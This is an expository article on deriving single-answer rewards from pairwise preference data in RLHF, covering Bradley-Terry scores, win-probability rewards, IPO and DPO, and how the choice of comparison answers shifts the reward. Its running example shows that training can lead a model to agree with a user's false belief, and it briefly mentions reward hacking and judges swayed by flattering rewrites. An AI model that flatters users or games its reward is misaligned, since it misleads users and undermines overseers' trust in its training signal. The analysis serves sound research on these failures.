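# Turning a pairwise preference model into a reward for single answers, and the bias it inherits from preference data

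## Comparisons, preference models and rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Usually, raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF, and variants in which another AI model does the rating, to turn a system that only continues text into an assistant.

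Raters compare pairs of answers, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each single answer. Most practitioners derive this reward using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption about how preferences arise. An alternative is to use the answer's average probability of winning against answers drawn from a chosen distribution. Either way, the reward inherits the patterns in the comparison data, including raters' systematic mistakes, and training pushes the language model (called the *policy* in reinforcement learning) towards answers that earn a high reward.

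### Why raters compare

A rater who grades a single answer from 1 to 7 needs a private standard for what a 5 is, and these standards differ between raters. Raters can choose between two answers without one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons for this reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, training simulated robots and Atari players on human choices between video clips a second or two long. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that judging is also easier than writing, since people can often say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

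The cleanest recent test comes from outside language models. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings on five aesthetic dimensions. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

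The gain looks smaller for text. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to mark errors in one translation at a time, to mark errors in two side by side, or to pick the better of two. On English-to-German text, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance) rose from 0.23 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time to 0.36 when they marked them side by side, but only to 0.24 when they just picked the better translation, which is the kind of judgment most preference datasets use.

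Comparisons also have a drawback: a choice between two answers doesn't show how good either one is, since both may be excellent or both useless. Zhao and colleagues still needed ratings to put their rankings back on an interpretable scale. Ratings and choices also measure slightly different things. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for the same pairs of answers, and the order implied by people's ratings failed to match their direct choice in 58% of cases. The disagreement is less serious than that figure suggests, because a tie in one format and a preference in the other counted as a mismatch, and the mismatched pairs tended to be close in quality. But people also seem to have applied different criteria in the two formats, giving denser answers higher ratings but favoring accuracy in direct choices.

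The strongest counter-evidence concerns AI judges rather than people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a language-model judge had ranked second, rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge evaluate them again. The preference flipped about 35% of the time when the judge compared answers in pairs and 9% when it scored each answer separately. Separate scoring may have been steadier partly because a seven-point scale is too coarse to register many changes of any kind. Still, putting two answers side by side can magnify whatever differs between them, relevant or not.

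### What a comparison dataset holds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes the standard comparison record as a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻) containing the prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. Raters often also mark on a graded scale how much better the preferred answer is, but Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset*, a loader for data in the style of Anthropic's early helpfulness comparisons, expects columns with those two names.

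The triple has no field for where the answers came from. This is a real loss, because each label records a win over one particular opponent, and opponents vary a great deal from one project to the next:

- For InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Most of the answers came from a model already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, and some from later versions trained by reinforcement learning.
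- For its image-and-text data, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes comparisons between outputs of two different models, from a pool that the team updated weekly.
- In the dataset of *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the winning answer in 91% of the pairs, while the losing answers came from several models. A reward model could fit much of such data by learning to tell people from machines.

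Papers often describe the mix in prose, as these do, without labeling the individual pairs. *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset of 4.5 million pairs for training models to call software tools, goes further than most by reporting how many pairs each model generated.

### Models that read two answers and models that read one

A *preference model* takes a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and returns P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a rater would prefer y. A *reward model* takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. Papers do not always distinguish the two names, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in production, calls both of them preference models. Its developers trained one of each from the same 70-billion-parameter base. They used only the one-answer model's scores to guide reinforcement learning. They used the two-answer model in evaluation, partly to check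 for reward hacking, where training raises the score without improving the answers.

That division of labor follows from how the training loop works. The policy writes an answer, the answer receives a reward, and an update makes the answer more or less likely. In the InstructGPT setup, the environment presents a prompt, accepts one answer, returns one number and ends the episode, so a preference model has no second answer to compare. Developers can supply one, but they have to choose which, and the comparisons can take many more model calls. Scoring 16 answers singly takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair among them takes 120. The computation that pairwise judges require during training motivated *IRPM* (2026), which uses pairwise data to train a judge of single answers.

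### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard bridge dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, works through the step to the form used for language models. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), then divide top and bottom by the first item's strength:

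P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

To fit the scores, developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair this means minimizing the logistic loss:

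loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the model already scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and the update raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences, which is a good description because the training data contain no target scores for individual answers. Once trained, though, the model can score a single answer, as reinforcement learning requires.

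The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the data determine the scores only up to an additive constant. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted probability the same. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to an average of zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labelers' own demonstration answers averaged zero.

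The formula rests on a strong assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it requires preferences to be free of cycles, to be determined by a single number per answer, to depend only on the difference between the two numbers, and to be the same whoever the annotator is. It adds that real preferences often violate these conditions. A preference model can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but no set of scores can. The fitting procedure returns scores even then, and what they measure depends on which answers were compared with each other in the data.

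### From rewards to a trained policy

Maximizing a learned reward without restraint invites the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed model, the *reference policy* π_ref:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number τ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. Ouyang and colleagues write τ as β, whereas Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it as 1/β, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model in the first paper but lets it move further away in the second.

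For a given prompt, the best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof that π* uniquely maximizes J(π). Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) over all answers, the constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives J(π)/τ = −KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z. Since log Z does not depend on π, J(π) is largest when −KL(π ‖ π*) is largest. That term is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

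Under this formula, training multiplies the odds of y over y′, relative to the reference policy, by exp((r(y) − r(y′))/τ). An additive constant in the reward cancels, so the arbitrary choice of zero has no effect. The size of the reward gaps has a large effect. A lead of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 when τ is 1, and by about 55 when τ is 0.1. An answer that the reference policy would never give stays at probability zero, whatever its reward. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

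Best-of-N selection uses a reward without further training the policy. In the version Bansal and colleagues use, the model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring positive scores, for example, keeps their order and so leaves the selected answer unchanged, but it would change the optimum of the KL-penalized objective.

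Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, trains the policy on groups of answers that it writes to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Because the algorithm uses the group average, developers don't need a separate network to estimate the expected reward, and adding the same constant to every reward has no effect. Developers who want to reward answers by comparison can also compare each answer with the others in its group.

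### Two distributions that share a name

A reward defined as a probability of winning needs a *comparison distribution*, μ, from which the opposing answers come. μ is easy to confuse with π_ref because papers call both "the reference". Azar and colleagues use "reference policy" for μ when describing the pairs that raters see, and again for π_ref in the KL penalty. Halpern and colleagues use separate symbols for the base policy and the distribution that supplies candidate answers.

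Replacing the reference policy π_ref changes the odds from which training starts but not the rewards. Replacing μ, the distribution of opposing answers, can change the rewards themselves, because each answer is then compared with different opponents. The two are easy to confuse because one model often fills both roles. In InstructGPT, the supervised model was the reference for the KL penalty and wrote most of the answers that labelers compared, and its largest version was also the baseline for reporting win rates. The mathematics doesn't require one model to fill both roles, and the roles are separate when the answers come from a pool of models that changes weekly, as at Meta.

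### Bias and disagreement

*Preference-data bias* is a systematic gap between what raters choose and the quality their choices should measure. It differs from random disagreement, though both produce labels that look wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of each. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which is a bias if raters do it regularly.

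Raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed 73% of the time, and Bansal and colleagues report 63% among theirs. We can learn little about bias from these rates, because a shared bias makes raters agree more.

Collecting more labels helps with random noise but doesn't remove bias. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, a true preference of 80% appears as 77%. Raters still choose the better answer more often, and extra labels make the estimate of 77% more precise. For bias, suppose two answers are equally good but one sounds more confident, and 60% of raters choose that one. Extra labels make the estimate of 60% more precise but don't move it towards 50%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this pair scores the confident answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.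 At τ = 0.1, that difference is enough to multiply the odds of the confident answer over the other more than fiftyfold.

A 60–40 split can also reflect real differences in what people want. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard reward learning treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy measurements of one shared truth. Where values really differ, there may be no such truth, and the minority has made no error.

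The label alone does not show which of these produced it. Repeated judgments help with part of the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports 25 human ratings for each answer, enough to show where people agree and disagree. An independent standard of quality is needed to tell whether a shared preference is a mistake. Tripathi and colleagues had one in part of their study, where the task was to follow formatting instructions and a program could check compliance. They built pairs in which both answers complied fully and told the judges to consider only compliance, but the judges declared a tie in at most 7.3% of side-by-side comparisons.

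## Theory: defining a reward as a probability of winning

A win-probability reward does without Bradley-Terry scores and averages the preference probabilities themselves. For an answer y and a comparison distribution μ,

r_μ(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[P(y ≻ y′)].

In the formula, the reward for y is the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks y over an opponent y′ drawn from μ.

This reward lies between 0 and 1, and it averages 0.5 over answers drawn from μ, because the two answers' probabilities of winning sum to 1 in every pair. A reward of 0.5 means that an answer does as well as a typical draw from μ, whereas the zero of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. The reward is still relative, since an answer can earn 0.9 either because it is good or because the answers drawn from μ are weak.

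Azar and colleagues define a whole family of such rewards by applying a function Ψ to each probability before averaging:

g(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))].

Ψ can be any function that never decreases, so a likelier win never counts for less. Adding the KL penalty gives their Ψ-preference optimization (ΨPO) objective:

maximize E_{y∼π}[g(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the usual RLHF objective with g as the reward, so the best policy is again proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ).

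### A running example

Take an invented but familiar case. A user states a false belief, and the model can correct it (C), agree with it (G) or hedge (H). Raters choose the correction over the agreement 45% of the time, the correction over the hedge 70% of the time, and the agreement over the hedge 55% of the time. Each answer ties with itself at 0.5. Suppose that μ and π_ref both give each answer a probability of one third, and that τ is 0.1. With Ψ(q) = q, the rewards and the best policy are:

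| Answer | Against C | Against G | Against H | Reward r_μ | Share of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction (C) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.550 | 47.4% |
| Agreement (G) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.533 | 40.1% |
| Hedge (H) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.417 | 12.5% |

The correction ranks first even though most raters prefer the agreement to it, because it beats the hedge by a much wider margin than the agreement does. But its lead is only 0.017, which makes the correction just 1.18 times as likely as the agreement, so the trained model endorses the false belief in two answers out of five. The order also depends on weighting the three opponents equally, and a different μ can reverse it.

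No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these numbers, although they contain no cycle. The agreement leads both the correction and the hedge by 0.20 on the log-odds scale, so the correction and the hedge would need equal scores. Each would then win half the time against the other, but raters pick the correction over the hedge 70% of the time. The win-probability reward can handle such data because it doesn't require the three comparisons to fit on one scale.

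### The ordinary reward as a special case

The ordinary RLHF reward belongs to the same family. Azar and colleagues prove this by setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of winning, and assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds with scores r:

1. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of winning are the difference in scores, so Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′).
2. Averaging over opponents gives g(y) = r(y) − E_{y′∼μ}[r(y′)].

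The last term is the same for every answer, so dropping it leaves the ordinary reward r(y) without changing the best policy. The first step fails without the Bradley-Terry assumption. The average log-odds of winning can still serve as a reward in that case, but it may not equal the score a reward model would learn.

The result also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy on comparison pairs without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward, which must equal τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Substituting that expression for r in the logistic loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF and as ΨPO with log-odds.

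### When one answer always wins

The simplest alternative is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the win-probability reward r_μ. Azar and colleagues call the resulting method identity preference optimization (IPO). Its objective is

maximize P(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where P(π ≻ μ) is the average of r_μ over the policy's answers.

In the running example, replacing the identity with log-odds changes little once τ is adjusted. Near 50%, log-odds rise about four times as fast as probabilities, so a comparable penalty needs τ = 0.4, and the policy is then about 49% correction, 40% agreement and 12% hedge. The two rewards differ more when the probability of winning is near 0 or 1. Moving from a 50% to a 60% chance of winning adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. A log-odds reward can therefore increase more when a near-certain win becomes slightly more certain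 than when an answer wins over another tenth of the raters.

Azar and colleagues consider an extreme case with two answers, where y₁ always beats y₂ and μ and π_ref are both uniform. The log-odds of a certain win are infinite, so the best policy never gives y₂, however large the weight τ on the KL penalty is. With the identity in place of the log-odds, the rewards are 0.75 for y₁ and 0.25 for y₂, and the best policy gives y₁ with probability σ(0.5/τ). That is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, so τ still controls how far the policy moves from π_ref.

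Two win-probability rewards can never differ by more than 1, so training on them can multiply the odds between two answers by at most exp(1/τ). This limit is about 2.7 at τ = 1 but about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A bounded reward ensures that the penalty limits how far the odds can shift, but developers still have to choose a penalty strong enough to keep that shift small.

The labels for a pair of answers are often unanimous in a dataset, even though all possible raters would rarely agree. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, three labels will all favor it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze data in which each pair has one label and no answer appears in two pairs in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They prove that DPO's optimum gives every rejected answer a probability of zero but requires only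 that preferred answers keep some positive probability, so nearly all the probability can go to answers that never appear in the data. A larger τ can slow convergence to such a policy but doesn't prevent it.

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for data with one labeled pair per prompt. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the reference policy, while IPO's does. They note that the problem is milder in practice because constraints such as early stopping and weight decay change the policy that training produces. Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem in tests with three answers, one label per pair and no language model. DPO converged to always giving the top answer at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

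Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this failure than DPO, even if the two share an optimum, because its reward model underfits. When one answer in a pair is always preferred, fitting the data exactly requires an infinite gap between the two scores. A trained network stops well short of that, partly because developers regularize it, and the finite scores keep the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this protection, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also describes. Fisch and colleagues add that any reward model with finite outputs implies preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

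Azar and colleagues argue for this explanation but don't test it experimentally. Fisch and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a summarization task. They built training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, then trained policies to match the score differences of an explicit reward model. These policies performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and better on biased data, especially when the method also allowed for errors in the reward model. A bounded Ψ therefore doesn't provide everything that a separate reward model does.

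### Learning from recorded pairs

Estimating r_μ and then running reinforcement learning can be expensive, so Azar and colleagues derive a loss that trains the policy on recorded pairs. Let

h_π(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)),

which measures how far training has shifted the log-odds of giving y over y′. For the best policy, this shift equals (r_μ(y) − r_μ(y′))/τ. If the rewards were known, developers could fit the policy to these differences by least squares.

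The main step in the derivation replaces the unknown difference in rewards with the recorded label, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. For any particular pair, the label is a poor stand-in for the difference. But if both answers come independently from μ, averaging over pairs makes the two squared losses equal up to a constant. Counting each pair in both orders then gives the IPO loss:

loss = (h_π(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))².

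As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, the target is the same for every pair, however strong the preference. The strength of a preference affects the learned shift through conflicting labels. Suppose there are only two answers and 80% of raters prefer the first. Four-fifths of the labels pull the shift towards 1/(2τ), the rest pull it towards −1/(2τ), and the loss is smallest at 0.3/τ. This is the difference between the true rewards, 0.65 and 0.35, divided by τ. With a single label, the shift settles at 0.5/τ, as if raters were unanimous. IPO limits the harm from sparse labels but still overstates the preference.

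The derivation also requires μ to cover the same answers as π_ref. If μ leaves one out, infinitely many policies minimize the loss. Real datasets often violate the requirement that both answers come independently from μ, for instance when experts write most of the winning answers and models write the losing ones. The proof then no longer links the loss to a win probability against any single μ.

### Why win rate, and which version

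Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make an ambitious case for win rates: they prove that no other kind of measure respects both the preferences in comparison data and the frequencies with which prompts and answers occur. They consider any rule that takes a model, a distribution of prompts with raters' preferences, and a distribution of opposing answers, and returns a number. They impose two conditions:

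- **Preference-consistency.** With one prompt, one answer and one opponent, the number must be h(P(y ≻ y′)) for some strictly increasing function h.
- **Prevalence-consistency.** The number for a mixture must be the same mixture of the separate numbers. If a model gives the correction 70% of the time and the agreement 30% of the time, its number must be 0.7 times the correction's plus 0.3 times the agreement's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

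The proof starts by treating a model that gives various answers as a mixture of models that each give only one, and it splits distributions over prompts and opponents the same way. Applying the second condition three times turns the measure into a sum over combinations of prompt, answer and opponent, weighted by their probabilities. By the first condition, the value for each combination is h(P(y ≻ y′)), so the measure must be the average of these values. Any such average also satisfies both conditions. With one prompt and one answer, it is the ΨPO reward g(y) with Ψ = h.

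The proof is short, so the argument depends on its conditions. The first condition is hard to dispute if the aim is to reflect preferences, but it makes raters the final authority. When the only opponent is the correction, any measure that satisfies this condition ranks agreement with the false belief (0.55) above another correction (0.50).

The second condition is easier to challenge. It excludes measures of how well a model answers the prompt it handles worst, or of how varied its answers are. It also means that a mixture of answers can never score higher than its best component, so without a KL penalty there is always an optimal policy that gives a single answer. Hu and colleagues object to this outcome, which also occurs in DPO and IPO as the penalty shrinks. They prefer a policy that gives each answer with probability proportional to its Bradley-Terry strength.

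A measure can also reflect the comparisons accurately and still serve people badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models users who value answers differently, on a scale from 0 to 1, and who each make noisy comparisons according to their own Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the noise is low enough that a user picks an answer they value at 1 over one they value at 0 99.3% of the time. If each user provides one comparison, the paper's bound implies that any training method will, for some population, achieve only about 40% of the best possible average value. No choice of h can fix this, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about how much each user cares.

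The theorem also doesn't specify h. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, without a penalty, every h has the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds. If it doesn't hold, the choice of h can change which answer is optimal. In the running example, the theorem permits h(q) = σ(40(q − 0.5)), which mostly reflects which answer the majority prefers. The rewards become 0.54 for the correction, 0.75 for the agreement and 0.21 for the hedge, so agreeing with the false belief now has the highest reward.

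Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, find similar freedom in choosing Ψ in a two-player version, where the opponent adapts to the policy. If one answer beats every rival by majority, the policy is guaranteed to settle on it as long as Ψ(t) is less than Ψ(0.5) for t below 0.5 and at least Ψ(0.5) for t above 0.5. The identity and log-odds both meet this condition. In the running example, the policy settles on the agreement under any such Ψ.

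Experiments haven't settled the choice of h either. Zhang and Ranganath trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets, using the identity, the logarithm and log-odds as h, at four penalty strengths. None of the three consistently produced the highest win rate. The drop in loss during training predicted the win rate better than the choice of h did.

### Why the IPO loss is not a win rate

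The IPO objective is a win rate minus a KL penalty, but Zhang and Ranganath put the IPO loss in a separate class with DPO, for two reasons. First, the loss averages over stored pairs, whatever answers the policy currently gives, so it can fall while the policy shifts probability to poor answers that are missing from the data. Second, the loss for each pair measures the distance from a target, and this distance is not an increasing function of the preference probability.

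Even when the loss and the objective share an optimum, a lower loss before reaching it doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. Zhang and Ranganath give an example for DPO with three possible answers. One policy has a lower loss than another (0.59 against 0.64), but it has a slightly lower win rate (0.69 against 0.70) and is slightly further from the reference policy. They therefore recommend using measures other than the loss, such as the win rate, to choose among saved versions of a model.

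### Estimating the reward from samples

Averaging over every opponent is easy with three answers but impossible with all the answers a language model could write. The standard estimate is the average result against M opponents drawn from μ. If each result is a yes/no label from a new rater, the label equals 1 with probability r_μ(y), so the standard error is √(r_μ(y)(1 − r_μ(y))/M). This error is largest when the reward is one half, so it never exceeds 0.5/√M, which is 0.125 with 16 comparisons and 0.05 with 100.

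Such errors can hide differences that matter. The correction and the agreement in the running example differ by 0.017, and it takes about 1,800 labels per answer to reduce the standard error of that difference to 0.017. A preference model helps because it returns probabilities, which removes the randomness of individual raters and leaves only the variation between opponents. If its probabilities were exact, about 44 opponents per answer would give the same standard error. Real preference models also have systematic errors, which drawing more opponents doesn't reduce.

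Training can work with much noisier estimates because it averages over many prompts and updates. Zhang and Ranganath drew just one opponent for each answer, from the original model. But if each pair has only one yes/no label, the choice of Ψ is limited. Applying Ψ to a label gives either Ψ(0) or Ψ(1), and the average of these is a linear function of the preference probability. The identity, up to shifting and rescaling, is therefore the only Ψ that can be estimated without bias from single labels. Log-odds, for example, would turn every label into plus or minus infinity. This limit is a practical reason to prefer the identity, even though the uniqueness theorem doesn't single it out.

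An ordinary reward model can also supply the comparisons. Preference as Reward averages σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over sampled opponents. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the scores. It estimates an answer's rank F, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher, from a pool of M samples. This is the answer's win probability under a judge who always prefers the higher score and counts ties as wins. If repeated answers are rare, best-of-N selection multiplies an answer's probability by about N·F^(N−1). With N = 16, an answer that outscores 90% of samples becomes about 3.3 times as likely, while an answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

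## Theory: how the choice of comparison answers changes the reward

Developers who use a win-probability reward must choose μ, the distribution of opposing answers. For some preferences, this choice affects only the gaps between rewards, but for others it also changes which answer gets the highest reward, and so which answer training favors.

### When every choice of opponents gives the same ranking

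The difference between two answers' rewards is a single average over opponents z:

r_μ(y) − r_μ(y′) = E_{z∼μ}[P(y ≻ z) − P(y′ ≻ z)].

If y does at least as well as y′ against every possible opponent, this difference can't be negative, so y ranks at least as high as y′ under every μ. If y′ does better against even one opponent, y′ ranks higher under a μ that always supplies that opponent.

Bradley-Terry preferences always meet this condition. An answer y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), which rises with r(y) for any z, so an answer with a higher score does better against every z. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, without a KL penalty, every μ therefore leads to the same optimal policies, which give only the highest-scoring answers. The ranking result holds for any model, logistic or not, in which the chance of winning is an increasing function of the difference in scores. *The Covariate-Assisted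 Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that this class includes Thurstone's older model of comparisons.

Scores aren't strictly necessary either. The answers only need an order in which a higher answer does at least as well as a lower one against every third answer. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) calls this condition *strong stochastic transitivity*. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that it is equivalent to a condition that is easier to check: if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the majority preferring A to C must be at least as large as either of those majorities.

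The points above concern the ranking of answers, but the ranking of policies can still depend on μ, because a policy gives a mixture of answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that maximizing the average Bradley-Terry score can conflict with maximizing the chance of winning, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose one policy gives answers with scores of 10 and −1 equally often, while another always gives an answer with a score of 1. The first has the higher average score, but against a comparison answer with a score of 0 it wins 63% of the time and the second wins 73%. Against a comparison answer with a score of 9, the first wins 37% of the time and the second almost never. If training could produce any policy, the best choice would be to always give the answer that scores 10, whatever μ is. Real training has to compromise,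 and μ affects which compromise looks best.

### A reversal without a cycle

The running example, in which the model can correct a user's false belief, agree with it or hedge, fails the condition. The correction does better than the agreement against hedges (0.70 against 0.55), but the agreement does better by 0.05 against both of the other opponents. If h is the share of hedges in μ, then

r_μ(C) − r_μ(G) = 0.15h − 0.05(1 − h) = 0.2h − 0.05.

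The correction therefore ranks first only if hedges make up more than a quarter of the opponents. The table shows the rewards for four choices of μ, along with the best policy when π_ref stays uniform and τ is 0.1.

| Opponents | Reward: correction | Reward: agreement | Reward: hedge | Policy: correction / agreement / hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of each | 0.550 | 0.533 | 0.417 | 47.4% / 40.1% / 12.5% |
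| 60% corrections, 20% agreements, 20% hedges | 0.530 | 0.540 | 0.370 | 43.3% / 47.9% / 8.8% |
| Only corrections | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.300 | 35.9% / 59.2% / 4.9% |
| Only hedges | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 73.6% / 16.4% / 10.0% |

A developer might move from the first row to the second by replacing an old model with a better one that usually corrects the user. The better comparison answers make the reward worse, because the correction's advantage comes from beating hedges by a wide margin, and the new model rarely hedges.

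These preferences contain no cycle, since the agreement beats both other answers and the correction beats the hedge. They also satisfy *moderate* stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the smaller of those two majorities. The agreement beats the correction 55% of the time and the correction beats the hedge 70% of the time, so the agreement's 55% against the hedge just meets the minimum. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 70%, and the agreement would then rank first against any mixture of opponents. Under Bradley-Terry, the figure would have to be 74%.

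Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities only moves the threshold from 25% hedges to about 24%. A close overall fit to Bradley-Terry doesn't prevent the problem either. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) compares a ranking by average win probability, with all opponents weighted equally, to a ranking by Bradley-Terry strengths. The two rankings agree when the model holds, but with n items, a departure from the model of order 1/√n can be enough to make them put two items in opposite orders, even if the items' average win probabilities differ by a fixed amount.

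### Opponents that are too weak

Even when μ can't change the ranking, it can make the gaps between rewards too small to be of much use. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and two answers score 4 and 5 points above the opponent. They win 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so their rewards differ by only 0.011. Against an opponent halfway between them, they would win 37.8% and 62.2% of the time, a difference of 0.245. At τ = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the better answer over the other by about 1.1 with the weaker opponent and 11.6 with the halfway one. Opponents that are far too strong cause the same problem, because both answers then almost always lose.

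Small gaps are also harder to detect. With yes/no labels, reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.011 takes about 190 comparisons per answer, but reducing it to 0.245 takes only 8.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for programs that learn games such as chess and Go. If the chance of winning follows a logistic curve, a program training against a much weaker opponent gets almost no learning signal. The paper recommends self-play for such games because the opponents improve along with the learner.

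Two other methods restore the signal but amplify errors. A log-odds reward keeps the gap between the two answers at 1, but if the preference model puts the stronger answer's chance of winning at 99.8% instead of 99.3%, the reward is off by 1.2. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps and any noise in them.

### Where the opponents can come from

**A fixed earlier model** can supply the comparison answers, and the usual choice is the model from which training starts. The average reward then begins at 0.5 and rises as the new model beats the old one more often. Schweisthal and colleagues call the model that wrote the logged answers a particularly convenient opponent. The recorded comparisons are already against that model's answers, so estimating a win rate against it doesn't require Bradley-Terry.

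Using a fixed set of comparison answers can also save computation. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each new answer with a few "anchor" answers from the reference policy. With 16 new answers and 4 anchors, this takes 64 comparisons instead of the 120 for comparing every pair of new answers. The main drawback is that an improving policy eventually beats the anchors nearly every time. The reference policy's habits also determine what training rewards, as the hedges do in the running example.

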